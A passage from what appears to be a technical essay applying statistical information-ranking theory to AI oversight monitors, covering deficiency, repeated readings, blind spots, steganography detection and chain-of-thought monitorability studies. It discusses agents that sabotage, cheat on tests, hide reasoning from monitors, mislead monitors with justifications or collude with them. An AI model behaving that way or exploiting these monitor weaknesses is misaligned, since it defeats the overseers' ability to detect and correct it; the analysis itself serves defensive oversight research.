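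$$Q(t \mid \theta) = \sum_s P(s \mid \theta)\, K_\theta(s, t), \qquad \sum_{t \le c} K_\theta(s, t) \;\text{ never decreases as } \theta \text{ rises}$$

The following probabilities meet the condition for Liu's pair.

| State, from lowest to highest | Report "short" after a short log | Report "short" after a long log |
|---|---|---|
| 2, cheating | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| 0, honest | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| 1, sabotage | 8/9 | 5/18 |

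They reproduce Q exactly. In sabotage runs, for example, the probability of "short" is 1/5 × 8/9 + 4/5 × 5/18 = 2/5. Neither column decreases from top to bottom, so P ranks above Q in Lehmann's order. No overseer could carry out this procedure, because it requires knowing when the agent is sabotaging. The procedure still matters because the extra noise only makes the highest state look more like the lower ones, which can't help in a monotone problem.

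Suppose the overseer can tighten the tests, change nothing or restrict the agent's tools, which are the right responses to cheating, honest work and sabotage respectively. The three states are equally probable, and the overseer loses 1 if its response is one step away from the right one and 2 if it is two steps away. With P, it does best to tighten the tests after a short log and restrict the tools after a long one, for an expected loss of 0.60. With Q, neither observation is strong enough to justify a change, and the expected loss is 0.67. P is better here because the overseer needs to know whether cheating or sabotage is more likely, and P is good at showing that.

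Lehmann's order does not cover the audit problem, because no ordering of the three states makes the problem monotone and also gives the channels monotone likelihood ratios. In a monotone problem with two actions, the better action can change at most once along the order. With the states ordered cheating, honest, sabotage, it changes twice, since auditing is better at both ends and continuing is better in the middle. Moving honest work to one end would make the problem monotone, but the channels would no longer have monotone likelihood ratios. With the order honest, sabotage, cheating, for example, the probability of a short log with P goes from 1/2 down to 1/5 and then up to 4/5.

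Lehmann's monotone problems are a fairly narrow class. Quah and Strulovici's *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (2009) widened it with a condition on payoffs that covers both Lehmann's condition and the single-crossing condition common in economics. Single crossing means that if a higher action is better than a lower one in some state, it is at least as good in every higher state. Interval dominance requires this only when the higher action is also at least as good as every action between the two. Payoffs may therefore dip and recover between actions, which Lehmann's condition didn't allow. Lehmann's ranking of channels still holds for this larger class, but the audit problem violates the wider condition too.

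An overseer who wants to use Lehmann's order has to check the monitor as well as the decision. Severity gives a natural order of responses, but suspicion scores don't always rise with severity. A capable saboteur may leave fewer traces than an agent that clumsily cheats on a test, and then the highest scores indicate the less serious problem. With two states, the overseer can fix a badly ordered score by sorting observations by likelihood ratio, but with three or more, there may be no order that works for every pair of states.

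Chen ranks channels without requiring monotone likelihood ratios. Each state has a number, such as its severity, and one channel ranks above another if, at every prior, the expected severity after an observation is more spread out. The ranking depends only on the order of the severities. For channels with monotone likelihood ratios, it is the same as Lehmann's order. For other channels, it guarantees better decisions only in two-action problems with single crossing and in problems that split into these.

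Standard measures of information can favor the wrong channel when a decision isn't monotone. Cheng and Kim prove that the expected reduction in entropy always agrees with Lehmann's order, so it favors P over Q in Liu's example. With equally probable states, P reduces entropy by an average of 0.185 bits and Q by 0.058, but P's information doesn't help an overseer decide whether to audit.

### Two states leave only thresholds to narrow

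When the only states are *benign* and *misbehaving*, restricting the decisions to monotone or two-action problems doesn't let us rank any more pairs of channels, because Lehmann's order, the zonotope order and Blackwell's order coincide. Blackwell had already noted this for comparisons limited to a fixed number of actions.

When a run has only two possible states, misbehaving or benign, considering only monotone problems does not let us rank more pairs of signals. Any two-state problem is monotone, in the single-crossing sense, if the overseer orders its actions by how much higher their payoff is when the run is misbehaving than when it is benign. Stopping a run then ranks above reviewing it, and reviewing ranks above allowing it. Restricting the overseer to two actions does not help either, because any two-state problem with more actions can be split into two-action problems.

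Börgers narrows the class further, to problems that differ only in κ, the posterior probability of misbehavior above which the overseer stops a run. The overseer gets 0 for stopping a run, κ for allowing a benign one, and −(1 − κ) for allowing a misbehaving one. To establish dominance, it is enough to compare the two channels at each κ that equals one of the first channel's posteriors.

For monitor A at a prior of 50%, these are about 34% (when A is silent) and 98% (when it flags). At 34%, A is worth nothing, because the overseer does no better with it than by stopping every run. C is worth about 0.10 there, so A doesn't dominate C.

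Every remaining two-state problem is described by its threshold, so ranking more channels requires ruling out some thresholds, which takes information about costs and priors. For example, if an overseer is confident that at most 1% of runs are misbehaving and that a miss is at most 40 times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted cost ratio is at most about 0.40. C doesn't overtake A until the ratio reaches 0.475, so the overseer can choose A.

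If the overseer has more than two actions, these limits have to cover every threshold between those actions. At a 1% prior, with a loss of 45 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, A is slightly better than C for an overseer who can only stop or allow runs. If the overseer can also send runs to a reviewer, at a loss of 0.2 each, allowing a run is worthwhile only when the probability of misbehavior is below about 0.44%. Misbehavior occurs in 0.51% of the runs that A doesn't flag, so the overseer would review every run and A would be useless. It occurs in only 0.13% of the runs that C doesn't flag, so the overseer can allow those and review the rest, which reduces its expected loss from 0.20 to about 0.09 per run.

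## Approximate dominance and repeated observations

Narrowing the set of decisions helps rank monitors A and C only if the overseer can rule out some thresholds. The overseer can also relax Blackwell's test while keeping every decision problem, either by accepting a slightly wrong imitation or by taking many readings from each channel and comparing the results.

### Imitation with a small error

The garbling test gives only a yes or a no, so A dominates B if B's false-alarm rate is 0.80% but not if it is 0.79%. In 1964, Le Cam introduced a number that measures how badly the test fails. The deficiency of channel *P* relative to channel *Q* is the smallest worst-case error with which someone can process *P* to imitate *Q*:

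$$\delta(P, Q) = \min_{K} \max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \big| Q(t \mid \theta) - (PK)(t \mid \theta) \big|$$

Half the sum is the total variation distance between the imitation and the real channel in state θ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of observations. For a monitor that either flags a run or stays silent, it is the difference between the two flag rates. The formula takes the state with the larger error and then looks for the *K* that makes this error as small as possible. A deficiency of zero means that *P* dominates *Q*. (Liu leaves out the factor of one half, which doubles every figure.)

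The deficiency δ limits how much an overseer can lose by having *P* instead of *Q*. In any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, the overseer can take its best rule for *Q* and apply it to the imitation of *Q* made from *P*. In each state, this changes the expected payoff by at most δ, so the overseer loses at most δ whatever its prior. The limit can't be lowered, because in some problem of this kind the loss is exactly δ. If payoffs span a range of 50, the limit is 50δ.

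When B's false-alarm rate is 0.79%, the deficiency of A relative to B is about 0.0001, so an overseer can treat A as dominating B for nearly all purposes.

The errors are larger for A and C. To imitate A, an overseer with C should pass on about 46% of C's flags and flag nothing else, which makes both rates wrong by 0.083. To imitate C, an overseer with A should repeat all of A's flags and also flag about 40% of the runs A doesn't flag, which makes both rates wrong by 0.202.

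| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% |
| Best imitation of A using C | 41.7% | 9.3% |
| C | 90% | 20% |
| Best imitation of C using A | 69.8% | 40.2% |

The overseer can lose this much in practice. Suppose it has to name the state and gets a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. When 2 in 11 runs are misbehaving, it is right 90.1% of the time with A and 81.8% with C, a difference of 0.083 in expected payoff. When about two thirds are misbehaving, it is right 66.4% of the time with A and 86.6% with C. If deficiency is the only criterion, C is the safer choice for an overseer that knows nothing about its decision problem.

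### Why deficiency says little about rare misbehavior

Few overseers expect 18% of runs to misbehave, let alone two thirds. At a prior of 1%, A flags 50 misbehaving runs and 99 benign ones in every 10,000. The best imitation of A flags about 42 misbehaving runs and 918 benign ones. About one in three of A's flags is correct, compared with one in 23 of the imitation's. The deficiency gives equal weight to an eight-point rise in the false-alarm rate and an eight-point fall in the detection rate, although benign runs are 99 times as common.

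At this prior, the guarantee that C is at most 0.083 worse than A is also uninformative. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an overseer with no monitor can treat every run as benign and lose at most 0.01 compared with one who has a perfect monitor, because it can go wrong only in the 1% of runs that are misbehaving.

One remedy is to weight the error in each state by its prior probability. With this weighting and a 1% prior, the best way to imitate A using C is to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, which leaves a detection rate of only 4.5%. The weighted error is 0.0046, nearly half of the 0.01 prior. An overseer who considers a miss 22 times as bad as a false alarm would lose exactly this much by having C instead of A. But the weighted measure needs a prior, which Blackwell's approach was meant to avoid.

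Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, instead look for a guaranteed share of the other channel's gain. They allow whoever processes *P* to give each observation *s* a weight γ(*s*), which may be greater than 1:

$$Q(t \mid \theta) = \sum_s \gamma(s)\, P(s \mid \theta)\, K(s, t)$$

If this works with no weight above β, then in every decision problem *P*'s gain over having no channel is at least 1/β times *Q*'s. With two states, such weights exist exactly when *P*'s highest and lowest posteriors are at least as extreme as *Q*'s.

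Suppose an investigator examines a random tenth of all runs and always reaches the right verdict. Reproducing A's table from the investigator's reports requires a largest weight of 4.9, so the investigator gives any overseer at least 20% of the gain that A gives. The investigator's deficiency relative to A is 0.195, which would be uninformative for an overseer with a 1% prior.

Kim and Obara's approach doesn't help compare monitors A and C. Each is useful in some problems where the other has no value, so neither guarantees any share of the other's gain.

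### More readings for a fixed decision

One flag from C is weak evidence of misbehavior, but repeated flags can be very strong evidence. If the readings are independent given the state, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ten flags in a row from C are over three million times as probable for a misbehaving run as for a benign one. With enough readings from either monitor, the overseer will almost always make the right decision, and the monitors differ only in how quickly the error rate falls as readings are added.

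Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, worked out this speed. The overseer goes wrong only when the readings add up to misleading evidence, and the probability of such an unusual total falls exponentially with the number of readings. For a channel with two states, the rate depends on a single number:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 1} \; \sum_s P(s \mid \text{misbehaving})^{t}\, P(s \mid \text{benign})^{1-t}$$

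For large *n*, the overseer's expected payoff after *n* readings is approximately *c*ρ<sup>*n*</sup>/√*n* below what it could get by knowing the state, where *c* depends on the decision problem but ρ does not. The quantity −ln ρ is called the Chernoff information, after Herman Chernoff, who used the same rate in 1952 to compare statistical tests.

For A, ρ is about 0.761 and the Chernoff information is 0.27 nats. For C, ρ is 0.707 and the Chernoff information is 0.35 nats. After many readings, each further one therefore removes about 24% of the remaining loss with A and 29% with C. Apart from degenerate cases, C is better than A in every fixed problem with finitely many actions once there are enough readings. Moscarini and Smith's formula doesn't cover channels with only two possible observations, such as A and C, but an earlier theorem by Torgersen gives the same ranking for them.

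The number of readings needed depends on the problem. Suppose the prior is 1% and a miss is 9.9 times as bad as a false alarm, so the weighted loss ratio *r* is 0.1. The table shows the scaled loss, *r*(1 − *d*) + *f*, when the overseer uses its readings optimally. Without a monitor, the scaled loss would be 0.1.

| Independent readings | Loss with A | Loss with C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0600 | 0.1000 |
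| 2 | 0.0449 | 0.0590 |
| 3 | 0.0422 | 0.0351 |
| 4 | 0.0318 | 0.0324 |
| 5 | 0.0197 | 0.0149 |
| 6 | 0.0124 | 0.0130 |
| 7 | 0.0083 | 0.0072 |
| 8 | 0.0062 | 0.0050 |
| 9 | 0.0054 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.0053 | 0.0021 |

The lead changes five times before C stays ahead. The number of flags is a whole number, so the overseer's cutoff moves in jumps, and some numbers of readings suit one monitor better than the other. The Chernoff information does not determine which monitor is better after four readings.

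Moscarini and Smith also calculate how many readings are worth buying. The remaining loss falls exponentially as readings accumulate, so the best number to buy rises slowly as the price falls. When the price is already low, cutting it tenfold adds about eight readings of A or about seven of C.

### One number of readings for every decision

Blackwell's order requires more, because the same comparison must hold for every overseer. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether *n* readings of one channel could dominate *n* readings of another when neither channel dominates on a single reading. Charles Stein and Torgersen found examples, though Moscarini and Smith later wrote that this never happens. Azrieli (2014), in *Comment on the Law of Large Demand for Information*, studied a ranking that places one channel above another if *n* readings of the first dominate *n* readings of the second for every sufficiently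 large *n*. It covers more pairs than Blackwell's order and fewer than Moscarini and Smith's.

In one of Azrieli's examples, the first monitor reveals the state half of the time and otherwise reports nothing. The second always names a state and is right 90% of the time. If there are two equally likely states, an overseer guessing between them is right 75% of the time with one reading of the first monitor and 90% with one of the second. With ten readings, the overseer is wrong about once in 2,000 cases with the first monitor and once in 1,100 with the second. Azrieli proved that the first monitor dominates with enough readings, although neither dominates on a single reading.

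Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, found the general condition for two states. It uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far apart a channel's two rows are. If θ is the true state and θ′ the other one, the divergence of order *t* is

$$R_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{t-1} \ln \sum_s P(s \mid \theta)^{t}\, P(s \mid \theta')^{1-t}$$

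As *t* approaches 1, this formula approaches the average log-likelihood ratio in favor of the true state. As *t* grows, the strongest evidence counts for more, and at infinity only the largest likelihood ratio matters. Mu and colleagues proved that one channel eventually dominates another exactly when its divergence is higher at every positive order and in both states. The theorem requires that the two channels' extreme likelihood ratios differ and that no observation from the dominated channel reveals the state with certainty.

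The proof that higher divergences are necessary is short. For each order, Mu and colleagues construct a decision problem in which a channel's value depends only on its divergence of that order. Taking *n* independent readings multiplies every divergence by *n*, so a channel that is less valuable than another in one of these problems with one reading is also less valuable with any number of readings. The proof that higher divergences are sufficient again relies on the probabilities of misleading totals.

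A and C fail the test in both directions.

| Order | A, run misbehaving | C, run misbehaving | A, run benign | C, run benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Infinity | 3.91 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.08 |

The last row contains the logarithms of the extreme likelihood ratios. The ratios themselves are 50 for a flag from A and 4.5 for a flag from C, while silence favors *benign* by a factor of 1.98 with A and 8 with C. This row alone shows that neither monitor dominates the other for any number of readings. After *n* readings, the largest possible likelihood ratio in favor of misbehavior is 50<sup>*n*</sup> with A and 4.5<sup>*n*</sup> with C. An overseer with *r* between 1/50<sup>*n*</sup> and 1/4.5<sup>*n*</sup> would stop a run if A flagged it every time, but would allow it whatever C's readings were. An overseer with *r* between 1.98<sup>*n*</sup>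 and 8<sup>*n*</sup> would allow a run if C stayed silent every time, but would stop it whatever A's readings were.

This is consistent with Moscarini and Smith's result. Every overseer with a fixed *r* eventually prefers C, but overseers with a smaller *r* need more readings, so no single number of readings is large enough for all overseers.

Whether the exceptions are realistic depends on how rare misbehavior is. With ten readings, C is useless only to an overseer whose *r* is below about 0.0000003. At a 1% prior, that overseer would have to consider a false alarm at least 34,000 times as bad as a miss, which is unrealistic. But if only one run in a billion is misbehaving, C is useless even to an overseer who considers a miss 290 times as bad as a false alarm. When misbehavior is very rare, A's stronger flags remain an advantage even after many readings.

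The possible loss from having the wrong monitor shrinks as readings accumulate. An overseer with ten readings of A can guess the state and then simulate ten readings of C based on that guess. The deficiency is then at most 0.011, compared with 0.202 for one reading. For an overseer simulating ten readings of A from ten of C, it is at most 0.006.

Dominance can take many readings to appear. Mu and colleagues prove that 8*b*²/η³ readings are enough, where *b* limits the size of the log-likelihood ratios and η measures how clearly the divergences differ. With *b* = 4 and η = 0.1, that is 128,000 readings, though they describe the bound as far from tight. Early on, dominance can also disappear as readings are added. In one of their examples, one channel dominates another with two readings each but not with three.

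Even A and C can be ranked if an overseer can take more readings of one than of the other. Mu and colleagues define a dominance ratio as the number of readings of one channel that each reading of the other can replace in every problem when samples are large. It equals the lowest ratio between the two channels' divergences over all orders and both states. For A and C, the lowest ratios are at infinite order. An overseer needs about 3.0 readings of A to replace each reading of C, and about 2.6 readings of C to replace each reading of A. In a single fixed problem, about 0.8 readings of C replace each reading of A when samples are large. Replacing A in every problem therefore takes over three times as many readings of C as replacing it in any single problem.

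The same divergences determine whether extra information could make a pair comparable. If one channel eventually dominates another, adding some independent third channel to both makes the first dominate the second. Since A and C fail the test, adding a third monitor with independent errors to both cannot make either dominate the other, unless the third monitor sometimes reveals the state with certainty.

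### The conjecture for three or more states

Mu and colleagues conjectured that a similar condition works for any finite number of states. Its inequalities compare the likelihood ratios among all the states together and include the order-1 divergence for each pair of states. They proved that eventual dominance implies these inequalities, but couldn't prove the converse.

Liu (September 2026) showed that the converse is false. The counterexample is the pair P and Q from the audit problem, where P is better at distinguishing any two of the three states. The pair meets every condition in the conjecture, but P doesn't dominate Q at any number of readings.

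The proof uses the case where Q shows "long" *n* times in a row. Relative to honest work, the likelihood ratios for sabotage and cheating are then (6/5)<sup>*n*</sup> and (8/15)<sup>*n*</sup>, and their product is (16/25)<sup>*n*</sup>. With P, every sequence of *n* observations gives a pair of ratios with this same product. Processing P's output can only average such pairs, and averaging different pairs with the same product always gives a higher product. To imitate Q, the overseer would therefore need a sequence from P with the same two ratios as Q's. If that sequence contained *m* long logs, 4<sup>2*m*</sup> would have to equal 9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is impossible for *n* ≥ 1 because no power of 4 other than 1 is a power of 9.

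Liu checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The check covers both the inequalities, which must hold over a continuous range of values, and the failure of dominance at every number of readings. The Lean code leaves no step unproved and adds no axioms of its own.

The counterexample depends on an exact tie. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples*, had already proved a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, which also requires strict inequalities in certain limiting cases. They didn't know whether any pair met the original conditions but not theirs. Liu's pair does. One of the limiting cases compares the largest value of

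$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{honest})}{\sqrt{P(s \mid \text{sabotage})\, P(s \mid \text{cheating})}}$$

and this is 5/4 for both channels. The tie disappears if someone replaces even 1% of Q's reports with coin tosses. It then follows from the result of Farooq and colleagues that P eventually dominates the altered channel.

The refutation therefore gives an overseer that can take several readings little reason to prefer Q. In the audit problem, only Q is useful if the overseer takes a single reading. But if it can read two logs from an agent whose state stays the same, two matching readings of P suggest a deviation and two different ones suggest honest work. Two readings of P are worth 0.787, compared with 0.733 for two of Q. Moscarini and Smith's results also favor P when there are many readings. With several states, the rate at which errors decline depends on the two states that are hardest to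 distinguish, and for that pair the Chernoff information is about 0.053 with P and 0.005 with Q.

Liu also proves the conjecture for some restricted families of channels. In one family, the state consists of several yes-or-no attributes, such as whether each module of a system is faulty. Each attribute has its own monitor, and the monitors' errors are independent.

All these results assume the overseer decides in advance how many readings to take. An overseer who can stop as soon as it is convinced may rank channels differently. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) compares two channels that provide evidence against two wrong states at the same average rates. If both kinds of evidence tend to arrive together, the overseer can rule out both states sooner. An overseer clearing an honest agent would therefore benefit from a monitor whose reports count against sabotage and cheating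 at the same time.

### When repeated readings share a blind spot

The calculations for repeated readings assume that errors are independent once the state is fixed. If the state is whether a particular run is misbehaving, a further reading means applying the same monitor to the same record. A deterministic monitor gives the same answer every time, so ten readings are as informative as one. A language model that samples its answers may catch something on a second attempt, but it will keep missing whatever it can't recognize.

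If the state is whether a model has a standing tendency to misbehave, the overseer can observe many different runs. But those runs all come from one model, so its habits recur across them. If the model never writes its plans in its chain-of-thought, a monitor that relies on the chain-of-thought may miss every plan.

Moscarini and Smith point out that their analysis also covers readings that are not independent, provided the order of the readings doesn't matter. By de Finetti's theorem, such readings become independent once the states are divided finely enough. For an overseer, the finer states have to distinguish misbehavior the monitor can detect from misbehavior it can't.

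Suppose that in a tenth of misbehaving runs the reasoning reveals nothing, so C flags only 20% of them, the same rate as for benign runs. If C flags about 98% of the other misbehaving runs, its overall detection rate is still 90%, and its two-state table doesn't change. No number of readings can separate the hidden tenth from benign runs, so at *r* = 0.1 the overseer's loss with C can't fall below 0.01. If A's errors are independent, seven readings of A reduce the loss to 0.0083. The Chernoff information calculated from the two-state tables is nevertheless higher for C.

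A could also have a blind spot, such as sabotage that uses only ordinary commands. Testing each run once can't reveal it, because the detection rate is 50% whether A misses a random half of misbehaving runs or always the same half. Testing each run repeatedly can reveal it. If A's errors were independent, all ten readings of a misbehaving run would miss it only about once in 1,000 cases. So if A misses 5% of known misbehaving runs on all ten readings, nearly all of those runs are in its blind spot, and further readings are unlikely to catch them.

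## Overseers that cannot use everything they see

Suppose the state is a bit *Y* that is 1 if an agent is misbehaving and 0 if it is benign, with both values equally likely. A "split" channel shows the overseer two bits, a fair coin toss *K* and *Y* ⊕ *K*, which is 1 if *Y* and *K* differ and 0 otherwise. A "noisy" channel shows one bit that matches *Y* 80% of the time.

An overseer with the split channel can learn *Y* with certainty by comparing the two bits. It can then reproduce the noisy channel by flipping the answer with probability 20%. The noisy channel is therefore a garbling of the split one, so by Blackwell's theorem it can't be worth more in any decision problem.

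But an overseer who can read only one bit should choose the noisy channel. *K* is a coin toss, and *Y* ⊕ *K* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *Y* is, so with the split channel this overseer guesses *Y* correctly half the time. With the noisy channel, it is right 80% of the time. (The split channel is a one-time pad, the simplest unbreakable cipher, with *K* as the key and *Y* ⊕ *K* as the encrypted message.)

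Milder limits have the same effect. An overseer who reads both bits but weighs each as separate evidence is also right only half the time, because each bit alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs to a threshold, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, which is still below 80%.

The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof assumes the overseer can imitate the weaker channel and then follow its usual rule for that channel. The one-bit overseer can't do the imitation. A restricted overseer can rely on dominance only if it can perform the garbling and then apply any rule it could have applied to the weaker channel. This is easy for some garblings. For example, an overseer can imitate a log cut to its last hundred lines by ignoring the earlier lines.

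### Usable information

In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed measuring information relative to what a particular reader can do with it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, restate the definition and extend it. Let *D* be the set of rules an overseer can apply. Each rule *d* turns an observation *s* into a probability for each state, and its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true state. The usable information in a channel is the amount by which the channel lowers the best average log loss within *D*:

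$$I_D = \min_{d \in D} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log d(\theta)\big] \;-\; \min_{d \in D} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log d(\theta \mid s)\big]$$

In the first term, the overseer has no observation. If *D* contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues require *D* to include rules that ignore the observation, so usable information can't be negative.

The split channel has 1 bit of mutual information with *Y* but zero usable information for the one-bit overseer. The noisy channel has 0.28 bits of each.

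Log loss is an awkward measure for language models, because their probabilities are hard to compare and vary with differences in style. Overseers also tend to care more about accuracy or about missed misbehavior. The extended version therefore allows any payoff *u*, with rules that choose an action instead of a probability:

$$G_D = \max_{d \in D} \mathbb{E}\big[u(d(s), \theta)\big] \;-\; \max_{d \in D} \mathbb{E}\big[u(d, \theta)\big]$$

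Without restrictions on *D*, this is a channel's gain over having no channel. If the payoff is 1 for naming *Y* correctly and 0 otherwise, the split channel's gain is 0.5 for an ideal overseer and 0 for the one-bit overseer. The noisy channel's gain is 0.3 for both.

Processing a channel's output with a program can help a restricted overseer, because the program may be able to do things the overseer can't. It doesn't help an ideal overseer, who could do the same processing alone. For example, if a program compares the two bits of the split channel and reports the result, the one-bit overseer's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The report adds no information to what was in the two bits, but it puts that information in a form the overseer can use. Translating a French log for an overseer who reads only English helps in the same way.

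This kind of improvement can't raise a channel's value above the original channel's value to an ideal overseer. If the record doesn't depend on the state, no translation or summary of it will help.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues use the definition to look for steganography, meaning information that a model hides in ordinary-looking text. They compare how much a text helps an agent that can decode it with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that can't. Suppose a reasoning trace with hidden hints for a set of difficult unit tests raises the decoding agent's pass rate by 30 percentage points and the trusted model's by 6. The "steganographic gap" is then 24 points, and four fifths of the usable information is hidden from the trusted model. In controlled experiments, the gap varied with the strength of the encoding and with the monitor's ability. A tester can measure the gap without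 knowing what normal reasoning looks like, but the result depends on the tester's choice of trusted model and task.

### Two ways a monitor can fall short

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues analyze how a monitor that reads only the prompt *X* and the chain-of-thought *Z* can fall short of an ideal one. To assess whether the output will have some attribute *Y*, an ideal monitor would predict the output *O* using the agent's true probabilities, π(*O* | *X*, *Z*), and judge each possible output using the true probability of the attribute, *g*(*Y* | *X*, *O*). A real monitor has only approximations, *q* for π and *v* for *g*.

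Their measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average extra log loss from using one set of probabilities when another is correct. They prove that the monitor's total error ε satisfies

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid X,Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X,Z))\big]}_{\text{information gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g(\cdot \mid X,O)\,\|\,v(\cdot \mid X,O))\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

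and that the monitor's accuracy differs from the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε). The information gap measures how badly the monitor misjudges what the agent will do after writing this reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly it would judge the output even if it saw it.

The clean-up agent from the earlier example illustrates both. After mentioning disk space, it deletes the folder 80% of the time, and half of all deletions do harm. Suppose a monitor estimates only a 50% chance of deletion after such a mention and a 10% chance that a deletion does harm. The information gap is then about 0.04 and the elicitation error about 0.10. The total error is 0.13, just below the bound of 0.14.

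After a mention of disk space, the monitor estimates a 5% probability of harm, but the true probability is 40%. With the earlier losses (1 for an unnecessary restoration, 5 for a missed one), an overseer should restore the folder when the probability of harm is above 17%. An overseer that trusts this monitor never restores the folder, and its expected loss is 0.50 per run instead of 0.22. Correcting only the prediction raises the estimate to 8%, which is still too low to change the decision. If only the judgment is corrected, the estimate rises to 25% and the loss falls to 0.22. The remaining information gap doesn't increase the loss in this decision problem, because the estimate is already above the threshold.

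The two errors call for different remedies. Developers can reduce the information gap by choosing a monitor that predicts the agent better, or by training the monitor on samples of the agent's reasoning and outputs. They can reduce the elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, giving it more computing time, or improving its instructions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to encode their reasoning. They cite cases in which misleading rationalizations distracted the monitor or planted instructions hijacked it.

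If an agent does write its reasoning in a code, the information gap may matter more. A copy of the agent has no information gap, because it predicts the agent's outputs with the agent's own probabilities. This fits an earlier experiment by Stickland and Korbak, in which a model trained to write coded reasoning was its own best monitor. However, a copy of a misbehaving agent may not report what it finds. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists collusion between monitor and model among the known ways monitoring can fail.

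### Why reasoning beat actions in OpenAI's tests

For an ideal overseer who knows the prompt and is judging whether the output is harmful, the full output dominates the reasoning. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) found the opposite order in its tests.

They used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor and ran 13 kinds of evaluation on four OpenAI models. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model on the evaluations that don't require tools. The score was g-mean², on which random guessing gets 0.25.

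Averaged over the evaluations, monitors that saw only actions and final answers had middling scores. Monitors that saw only the chain-of-thought did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, and monitors that saw everything did better still. The advantage of seeing the reasoning varied by model. Monitors scored relatively high on Claude 3.7 Sonnet when they saw only its actions, but lower than on any other model when they saw its reasoning.

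In eight of the 13 evaluations, the state the monitor had to detect wasn't a property of the output. Six were "intervention" evaluations, where the monitor judged whether a change to the prompt influenced the answer. Two were "process" evaluations, where it judged whether the model reached a correct answer by one of the known methods. The ideal ranking of output over reasoning doesn't apply to such states.

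The scoring of the intervention evaluations shows how little a tester can learn from a model's answer alone. Suppose a model guesses among four options, so it picks option D 25% of the time. After the tester adds a hint that D is correct, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time. The tester can't tell from a single answer of D whether the hint caused it. From the two rates, the tester can infer only that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 such answers, or 71%. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor full marks for detection if it flags that share. In this example the hint actually caused 80 of the 85, so a monitor could get full marks while missing a quarter of the answers the hint caused.

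The other five evaluations do concern the outcome, such as whether the agent sabotaged a codebase or cheated on an impossible coding task. But in the codebase evaluation, the monitor didn't see the part of the prompt that told the agent to carry out a malicious side task. The ideal ranking assumes that the monitor knows the whole prompt. Here, the agent's reasoning may repeat the hidden instruction while its code looks like an ordinary mistake.

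A limited monitor may find in one sentence of reasoning what it would otherwise have to work out from a long series of commands. When Guan and colleagues gave a weak monitor more computing time, it did better on the same kind of record, and the improvement was steeper if the record included the chain-of-thought. This is evidence that monitors leave information unused, because extra time couldn't help an ideal overseer that had already extracted everything.

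An average over all 13 evaluations can't show how much each explanation contributes. The first two are enough to make the result compatible with the ideal ranking, and the effect of computing time shows that the monitor's limits also matter. A developer choosing which record to give a particular monitor should rely on tests of that monitor, because the ideal ranking assumes abilities it may not have. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, and they note that this may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's agents if agent and monitor tend to express things in similar ways. The information gap, in Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' terms, would then be smaller for those agents than for others.

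*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) later found the same order in two small models of a different kind. These models pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation without producing more text. Scores were again much lower when the monitor saw only actions. In a legal-judgment task, the smaller model's actions-only score fell from 93% with four loops to 32% with eight.

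The advantage of reasoning may shrink as models change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain-of-thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack, the model card also describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability". A better reader can't recover information that a model leaves out of its text.

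Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the "uplift" from reasoning, which is how much better a monitor does with the chain-of-thought than with actions alone. They found no developer that reports all five of their recommended indicators, though each has been reported by at least one. Uplift measures usable information, so it depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a developer upgrades its monitor between two reports, uplift could rise even though the model's reasoning has become less informative.

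### Records that make a monitor worse

A fuller record can't hurt an overseer who can ignore part of it, but many real monitors can't reliably ignore what they read. In 2026, researchers tested language-model monitors on sabotage tasks and found that they performed better with filtered information than with full transcripts in seven of eight pairings of monitor and environment.

This can happen with a credulous monitor. Suppose an overseer sees monitor A's flags and whether the agent's reasoning contains a justification, such as a claim that the user asked for an unusual change. Misbehaving agents write a justification in 60% of runs and benign agents in 10%, independently of whether A flags the run, so a justification is evidence of misbehavior with a likelihood ratio of 6. With the usual losses (50 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm) and a 1% prior, an ideal overseer stops every run with a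 flag or a justification. Using the justifications as well as the flags lowers its expected loss from 0.26 to 0.21.

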